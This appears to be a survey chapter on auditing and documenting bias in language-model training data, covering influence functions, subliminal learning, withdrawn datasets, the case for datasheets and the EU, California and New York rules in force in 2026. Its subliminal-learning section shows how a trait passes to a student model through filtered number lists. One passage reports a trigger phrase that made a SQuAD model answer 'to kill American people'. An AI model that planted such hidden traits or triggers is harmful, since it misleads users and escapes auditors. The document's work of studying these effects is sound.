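Exact matching is useful for tracing a slur or a stock phrase, but much less useful for most of the biases discussed so far, because a model learns to connect "nurse" with "she" from many differently worded sentences. Rewording also defeats exact matching in computer code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the system on code with variables and other items renamed. In longer passages, the new names broke the text into short fragments that matched many files, and the true source no longer ranked first.

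Influence functions try to measure cause more directly. They estimate how a model's output would change if a training example had counted for slightly more or less. In a common version, the influence of training example z on output x is approximately

∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the penalty that training is meant to reduce. ∇L(z) describes how training on z would change the model's parameters, and ∇L(x) describes the change that would make x more likely. H adjusts for how sharply the penalty responds to changes in different parameters. The result is positive when training on z would make x more likely.

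Each ∇L contains one number for every parameter, so calculating it for 3.2 billion documents and a model with 32 billion parameters would produce about 10²⁰ numbers. Because this would take so much computation, researchers use approximations. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) applied one to a model with 8 billion parameters and more than 160 billion tokens of text, about 3% of the amount that OLMoTrace searches. The approximation was the best method for finding examples that affected the model's predictions, but an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the relevant fact. The text that most influences an answer may therefore not be the text a reader would call its source.

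Attribution methods can also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares several and warns that relying on one may give an incomplete picture. It also points out that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. A company accused of training on biased text would have a reason to do this, so auditors should name their method in advance and preferably use more than one.

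### What auditors have to guess or cannot see

*Datasheets for Datasets* notes that finding unwanted bias often requires demographic information about individuals, which dataset makers may not have, partly for privacy reasons. Auditors of web text have to guess it from the words. Deas and colleagues found that such guesses can be unreliable, based on native speakers' checks of documents that a program had labelled as African American English.

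Rare dialects are especially hard to identify. Suppose that 1,000 documents in a corpus of one million are in a certain dialect, and that a program recognises 90% of them but wrongly labels 1% of the others as the dialect. It will find 900 real examples and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% of the documents it labels will be in the dialect, and an auditor who samples them will see mostly mistakes.

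Word lists also limit what an audit can find. Thaler and colleagues counted only male and female terms, so their results don't cover how Dolma portrays non-binary people. A search for known slurs will miss coded insults and new ones. Toxicity estimates also depend on the method. Across their ten corpora, Elazar and colleagues found toxic language in 1% to 16.5% of documents when they used an automatic classifier, and in 0.01% to 16.6% when they used a taxonomy of toxic language. An auditor who reports a single toxicity figure should explain how they got it.

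The most serious limit on audits is that most leading developers don't release their corpora. Outsiders can test whether a model has memorised particular phrases, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese state media, or audit an open corpus and assume that the closed ones are similar. Mahran and Simbeck suggest examining a model's internal activity to learn about its training data indirectly. Users of most commercial chatbots don't have access to that activity, and the method could at best reveal themes in the data rather than particular documents.

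### Traits that pass through clean-looking data

Even complete access may not be enough when a model wrote the data. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from apparently unrelated text. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
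2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

An auditor who read every line of this dataset would see only numbers.

The original experiments found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in a smaller Qwen model. In these cases the teacher and student came from the same base model. When *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) paired OLMo and Qwen models instead, the students' preferences for cats, dogs and tigers stayed near or below their starting levels.

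Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depends on the training method and on the standing instructions that precede a conversation. They mostly used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of added parameters and disappeared when they trained the whole model. Their Qwen model normally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers when the standing instructions matched those used in training, but in only about 13% when there were none.

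Those conditions now look too strict. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested small open models that differed in known ways. They compared students trained on a biased teacher's numbers with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how often a student preferred the target animal more than every control did, and the typical increase when that happened.

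| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base model therefore makes the effect much stronger but is not necessary. Contrary to Nief and colleagues' result, Tang and colleagues also produced the effect while training a whole model. Their strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came only after long training that damaged the student's general ability to predict text, so the amounts of transfer they measured may not apply to normal development.

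The numbers did contain a trace of the preference, but a reader would not notice it. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that kept only the frequencies of its first choices. These lists still passed on 40–92% of the preference in Pythia models, compared with 5–36% in OLMo models. An auditor could detect unusual frequencies by comparing the lists with an unbiased model's, but could not tell from the frequencies alone that they had anything to do with elephants.

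Tang and colleagues showed that a student model can acquire a trait from generated data even after every mention of the trait has been removed. They studied preferences for animals, trees and colours, so their results don't show that racial or gender prejudice spreads in this way. Auditors of generated data should find out which model generated it and test the student's behaviour as well.

### Correction, warning or withdrawal

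When an audit finds a serious problem in a dataset, its makers can correct it, warn its users or withdraw it. Errors are easiest to correct before release. While still building the corpus, Dolma's builders used findings from Elazar and colleagues' tools to fix errors in their software for removing duplicates. A later correction, such as ImageNet's removal of insulting categories, does not change older copies or models already trained on the data.

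Adding a warning to a dataset leaves it available, but users can ignore the warning. In 2019 a disclaimer appeared on the website of Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of photographs for testing face recognition, warning against using the dataset to conclude that a program is suitable for commercial purposes. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, found four commercial systems whose advertising cited their results on the dataset.

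Withdrawing a dataset seems the most decisive response. The best evidence about the effects of withdrawal comes from image datasets, but people copy and adapt language datasets in much the same way.

### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

Peng and colleagues analysed 946 papers that cited Labeled Faces in the Wild, MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC or their derivatives. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of faces, and DukeMTMC contained video of people on Duke University's campus. Their creators took both down in spring 2019, after an investigation raised ethical concerns about how they had collected the images and how others were using them.

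| What Peng and colleagues found | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in papers from 2020, in a 20% sample | 54 | 73 |
| Original dataset still available | Yes, on two sites | Not found |
| Derived datasets still available with original images | 5 | 2 |
| Online repositories still offering models trained on it | 20 | None found |

Scaling up from the sample gives an estimate of about 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC in a single year. The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers could not find every derivative. In a separate blog post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan counted at least 135 papers that had used DukeMTMC since its removal.

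DukeMTMC had more uses in the sample even though its original files had disappeared. Deleting them did little to stop researchers, who mostly worked with derivatives, especially a cropped version for recognising the same person in different videos.

Use might have grown faster without the withdrawal, so the counts do not rule out an effect. Some of the 2020 papers may also describe experiments that began before the datasets were withdrawn.

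Copies can also lose the original's restrictions. Microsoft licensed MS-Celeb-1M for non-commercial research only, but 18 of the 21 repositories offering models trained on it allowed commercial use. Peng and colleagues also found developers online who assumed that a dataset's licence did not apply to models trained on it. They make no claim about whether this is legal.

Users may not know that a dataset has been withdrawn. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) compared six datasets that their makers had withdrawn in whole or in part. Three had disappeared from their websites without explanation. Only the makers of Tiny Images asked people to stop using the dataset and delete their copies. Somebody uploaded MS-Celeb-1M to a file-sharing site less than two months after Microsoft removed it.

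Luccioni and colleagues propose that makers who withdraw a dataset publish a report with their reasons, a timetable and a way to appeal. They also want permanent identifiers for datasets, a central register of their status, and checks by conferences and journals. These measures would help researchers who reuse a dataset without knowing its history. They would have less effect on companies that never publish their work, or on models that already exist.

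If every copy of a withdrawn corpus were deleted, models trained on it could remain in use, but nobody could audit the text they had learned from. Peng and colleagues cite Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen's argument that researchers need access to datasets that have shaped systems in everyday use, including the bad ones. A restricted archive would keep the text available for audits, provided somebody paid to maintain it and decided who could use it.

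## Is documentation a prerequisite for responsible use?

Documentation and audits can reveal a dataset's biases, but both cost money and miss some biases. Some researchers still regard both as a condition of using a dataset. Rogers, for example, holds that any data is safe to use in research or products only if people know what and whom it represents.

### Documentation debt and the argument

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, introduced the term "documentation debt". Developers incur this debt when they collect a dataset without documenting it and let it grow too large to document afterwards. Documentation also gets harder with time, because annotators move on, websites disappear, and text removed by a filter is lost unless someone saved it. Bender and colleagues want developers to budget for documentation from the start and to collect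 only as much data as that budget allows them to document.

Critics dismissed the paper as political, or as "advocacy rather than research". Rogers answers that research papers often advocate something. The label also leaves the argument itself untouched. Its main steps can be set out as follows:

1. Widely used datasets carry biases that many of their users do not know about.
2. Such biases can reach an application and harm people.
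3. Anyone who deploys a system must take reasonable steps to foresee harm.
4. Without documentation or an audit, nobody can foresee some of that harm.

Therefore, responsible use requires documentation or an audit.

The word "audit" is ambiguous here. If it includes testing the finished system, premise 4 is hard to deny, because someone who has examined neither the data nor the system has little basis for foreseeing anything. But a developer could then meet the requirement by testing the system while knowing nothing about the data. The controversial claim is that someone has to examine or describe the data itself.

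The argument also works only if documenting or auditing the data is a reasonable precaution, which depends on what the system is for and who pays. A precaution can be the only way to foresee a harm and still be unreasonable, because it is very expensive or the harm is trivial.

### Hidden biases and the harm they cause

There is strong evidence that widely used datasets are biased, but little direct evidence about what their users know. There is good indirect evidence that users are unaware of the biases, since data cards say little about them and UnifiedQA's paper never named the corpus behind the model. But a bias that users don't know about can still be easy to discover. Anyone who trains a model on C4 today can read what its bad-words list removed. Premise 1 is therefore more convincing for private datasets than for famous public ones, where ignorance is often the user's own fault.

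Premise 2 is only that biases *can* reach an application, so one clear case is enough to establish it. The usual objection, that biases transfer unevenly from a pre-trained model to the systems built on it, is true but matters more for deciding which data to document first. Steed and colleagues concluded from their experiments that developers should pay more attention to dataset quality. The task dataset is a sensible place to start, because it can matter more than the pre-trained model and is usually much smaller and easier to document than a web corpus.

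A possible harm may still be rare, and few cases of real harm have been traced to a dataset. Premise 2 is therefore not enough to conclude that every developer must investigate every dataset with equal care.

Hardly anyone rejects premise 3, but people disagree about which steps are reasonable. American negligence law has a well-known test, named after the judge Learned Hand, under which a precaution is reasonable if

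B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. By this standard, a company that uses a language model to sort its own spam needs to do very little, and a company that uses one to reject job applicants needs to do much more.

### What tests of the finished system can miss

The best objection to the whole argument is that a deployer can test the application and ignore the data. Any harm to applicants comes from the tool's behaviour, which a test measures directly. Tests can also detect biases that come from post-training or first appear while a model is making decisions, which a description of the corpus would not reveal.

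Defenders of documentation reply that a test covers only what somebody thought to test. Rogers describes an extreme case in which researchers found text that made a question-answering model trained on SQuAD answer "to kill American people" to any question beginning with "why". The trick also worked on other models, which points to a weakness in the training data. An ordinary question-answering test would not have included such strange text.

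Testing every possibility is also impractical. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants in one group and 15% in another. A test would need about 690 qualified applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual level of statistical significance. Checking every combination of five dialects, four age bands, two sexes and 20 kinds of job would require about 550,000 applicants across 800 groups. Testers have to choose what to check, and documentation helps them do so. Few people would think to check whether a sexism filter reacts to the name of an Australian cooking show, but the data statement for the Hate Speech Twitter Annotations would give them a reason to.

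Tests also can't establish consent or provenance (where the data came from). Rogers cites research in which GPT-2 reproduced people's contact details that had appeared on only a few web pages. A test can show that a model has memorised an address, but not whether the person who lives there agreed to its use. This is a good reason for documentation, although it has little to do with bias. Someone who thinks responsible use means avoiding discrimination and nothing more could accept this and still prefer testing.

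Premise 4 is true as stated, because people can foresee some harms only if they know about the data. But they can foresee other harms only if they have tested the system, and they cannot foresee some harms either way. The case for documentation is strongest when a system has too many possible failures to test, or when the people it might harm are too few or too hard to reach for a good test sample. For a narrow tool with low stakes, testing may be enough.

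### Practical objections to documentation

Web corpora can be documented, although some people object that they can't. The three levels of documentation that Dodge and colleagues proposed don't depend on identifying individual authors, and with tools like Elazar and colleagues', size alone is no longer a good excuse for leaving a corpus undocumented.

More seriously, Bender and colleagues' rule that developers should collect only what they can document could worsen selection bias if followed strictly. The easiest text to document comes from newspapers, book publishers and public institutions, which keep records of their authors. Posts on an anonymous forum are much harder to document, but they may be where a dialect is written most often. It would be better to let developers keep such text and mark its authorship as unknown.

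Another objection is that nobody reads the documents. Nearly all the engineers who received a datasheet in Boyd's experiment opened it, but they were in a study and had only one dataset to consider. Even a document that developers ignore can later help an auditor, a journalist or a court find out what a company knew. But a deployer who has a datasheet and never opens it has not taken a reasonable step to foresee harm.

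A stronger objection is that paperwork replaces repair. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) examined a data summary for Microsoft's Phi-4 model. The summary answered a question about the use of public data by stating that Microsoft "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". A company can fill a form with such sentences and learn nothing. It can also describe a bias accurately, leave it in place and later cite the description as a warning. Documentation rules should therefore require developers to state what they did about each known problem, including when they did nothing.

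### Two employers

Two hypothetical employers each use a language model to rank job applicants. Employer A has complete documentation of the training data, from the web corpus to the preference judgements, but has never tested the tool. Employer B has tested its tool thoroughly on realistic applications from its own area and corrected the gaps it found, but knows nothing about its model's training data.

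| Question | Employer A: documents, no tests | Employer B: tests, no documents |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool rank older applicants lower? | Can suspect it | Can measure it, if it tested for age |
| Which other groups might the tool treat badly? | Has specific clues | Has to guess |
| Did the people in the data agree to its use? | Knows, if anyone recorded it | Doesn't know |
| Did a correction work? | Doesn't know | Can measure it |

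Employer B acts more responsibly towards its applicants. Employer A might be rejecting qualified people every day without noticing, and it can't tell from its documents how large the problem is or in which direction the final model is biased. If the documents include a warning about older applicants, for example, Employer A is arguably more to blame than someone who never saw one, because it knew what to check and didn't check it.

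That judgement depends on how good Employer B's tests are. If it tested for sex, race and age but not disability, it could be treating disabled applicants badly and have no reason to suspect it. A note that the training data contained few résumés with long gaps for illness might have prompted the missing test. Employer B should at least ask the vendor for documentation. If the vendor refuses, and another offers a similar tool with documentation, staying with the first becomes harder to defend.

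Documentation is not sufficient for responsible use, as the case of Employer A shows. Testing is necessary whenever a system helps make important decisions about people, but it is not always sufficient either. Documentation is necessary for establishing consent and provenance and, in practice, for finding some biases that testers would not think of. In many other cases it is helpful but not necessary, making testing easier and better targeted. The original argument therefore supports a duty to seek information about the data when the stakes are high, but not the broader conclusion that every use of an undocumented dataset is irresponsible.

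### Who should do the work

The cost test helps divide the duty between dataset makers, model developers and deployers. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a hiring tool's training data contain a problem that ordinary tests would miss, and that this problem would cost each employer's applicants a total of $500,000 in lost pay. The expected loss per employer is 0.02 × $500,000 = $10,000. If a data audit that would find the problem costs $200,000, it is not a reasonable expense for one employer. But if 1,000 employers use the tool, the total expected loss is $10 million, and the audit is well worth the expense for the developer.

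Money is a crude measure of the harm from discrimination, and a company shouldn't be free to discriminate whenever prevention is expensive. But the example shows why the main duty to document and audit shared data should fall on those who provide it, because doing this work once can protect everyone who uses the data.

Dataset makers should record what only they can know, such as which texts they discarded and who the annotators were. Model developers should pass this on and document their own filtering and post-training. Deployers know who will use the system and for what, so they have to check the documentation against that use and test the system. They can also introduce bias, which lawmakers acknowledge in the recitals (explanatory statements) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

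These duties should be lighter for volunteers. A small group that publishes the first corpus in its language may have no budget for an audit, and a strict rule could discourage it from publishing at all. A short statement of what the group knows and doesn't know about the corpus would cost little. A company that builds a product on the corpus can pay for the audit and any remaining documentation.

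### What the law requires in December 2026

The main laws divide up the problem differently. Some cover the data, while New York City's covers the results of hiring tools.

| Rule | Who must act | Must they check for bias? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Providers of high-risk systems | Yes, in the data | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, public summary of training data | Providers of general-purpose models | No | Since 2 August 2025; by 2 August 2027 for older models |
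| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI | No | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated hiring tools | Yes, in the results | Since 2023 |

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to making the argument's conclusion law. It covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the companies that develop these systems must have suitable practices for the data's origin, labelling and cleaning, and for any gaps in it. They must examine the data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. This answers the complaint about paperwork, because companies must do more than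 describe a bias to comply.

However, Article 10 is not yet in force for anyone. According to the law firm Cooley, lawmakers moved the deadline for hiring and other stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amending European Union regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight as the reasons. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published only one of the standards, on quality management. Companies therefore still lack most of the technical guidance meant to help them comply.

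The amendments did make some bias checks easier. Testing a system for racial or disability bias can require sensitive personal data, whose use European law restricts. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The amendments extend this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

A separate rule covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, providers of these models must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. They must also give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, though most open-source models are exempt from this second duty. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the maximum fine for failing to publish a summary is €15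 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) suggests that these summaries may help downstream companies assess the diversity of the data and protect people from discrimination. They should also make datasets easier to trace. Providers must name their large public datasets, and companies that scrape the web must list the sites that supplied the most text. A company that legally becomes a provider by modifying somebody else's model must name the original and link to its summary if there is one.

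The summaries will be much less useful for judging bias. Providers give the amount of text as one of three ranges, the middle of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, and they don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources. They have to describe the demographic make-up of the overall data only if this is readily available, relevant and feasible to provide. They must outline how they removed illegal content, but not how they made other choices about which data to keep. A company could therefore comply without mentioning a quality filter that removed most of the text in one dialect.

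Early compliance was poor. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found only four documents that their publishers presented as summaries, plus the similar one for Phi-4. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Gaps in documentation also affect models built on other models. One of the four summaries covers Bielik, a Polish model fine-tuned from a Mistral model. Without a summary from Mistral, Bielik's users can learn about the fine-tuning data but not the data used to train the original model.

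Blankvoort and colleagues also scored the documents on transparency. The Swiss model Apertus scored highest, at 93%, and Phi-4 lowest, at 33%. These scores measure how well a company completed the template, not how much outsiders can learn about the data. Bria, an image model, scored 87% partly because its developer used only licensed data, and the template requires little information about such data.

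The companies without summaries were not necessarily breaking the law, since companies have until August 2027 to publish them for models released before August 2025. The search also took place before the EU's AI Office could enforce the rule, so some companies may have published summaries since. The office gained that power on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

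California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must include the sources or owners of the data, the period of collection, and whether the data include personal information or copyrighted works, among other details. Developers must also say whether they cleaned or modified the data and why, which could reveal some filters that the European template would miss. But AB 2013 does not require them to describe the people who wrote or labelled the text, or to look for bias.

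New York City takes the opposite approach. The AI Downside explains that the city's law requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools and notice to candidates. The auditor compares results by sex and by race or ethnicity but doesn't have to examine the training data. In New York, Employer A would be breaking the law unless it commissioned an audit, while Employer B could comply without learning what the tool was trained on. The law doesn't require comparisons by age or disability, so an employer that tests only what it must could miss discrimination against older or disabled applicants.

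### Whether documentation leaves the cause untouched

A more radical criticism is that all of this treats a social problem as a technical one. In *On the Origins of Bias in NLP*, Elsafoury and Abercrombie (2023) trace biases in language technology to centuries of racism, sexism and homophobia. They draw on the sociologist Ruha Benjamin's idea of the "New Jim Code", new technologies that reproduce old inequalities while appearing more objective. They also attribute technical faults to social causes. Selection bias, in their account, arises partly because developers know little about the history of the groups missing from their data, and partly because most developers are white, able-bodied, heterosexual men.

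They conclude that the only way to fix bias in language technology is to address the social problems behind it and involve social scientists. A perfect datasheet would not change who gets hired or who is safe to write openly about their life, so future text would contain many of the same patterns.

Elsafoury and Abercrombie are right about where much of the bias comes from, but a remedy can be useful without addressing the source. Biderman and colleagues reduced gender bias in Pythia by changing pronouns in its training text, without any change in society. Google Translate can show both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor" while medicine remains unequal. Elsafoury and Abercrombie are probably right that technical work can't remove the cause of bias, but their claim is too strong if "fix" means preventing a particular harm to a particular applicant.

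Documentation can also serve Elsafoury and Abercrombie's own aims. They list a lack of accountability among the causes of bias, and complain that large companies publish impressive results without sharing the models or the data. People who want to hold a company responsible need to know what it used and what it knew. Good documentation can supply some of the social context that Elsafoury and Abercrombie find missing, if it describes the writers and annotators and the circumstances in which they worked.

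Their criticism is strongest for systems that should not exist at all. They mention software that infers race from surnames and postcodes, which a business could use to collect ethnicity data illegally. A developer could document every surname in the dataset and test the program's accuracy for every group without asking whether anyone should build it. To answer that question, the developer has to consult the people the system would affect and be willing to abandon the project if their objections are good.
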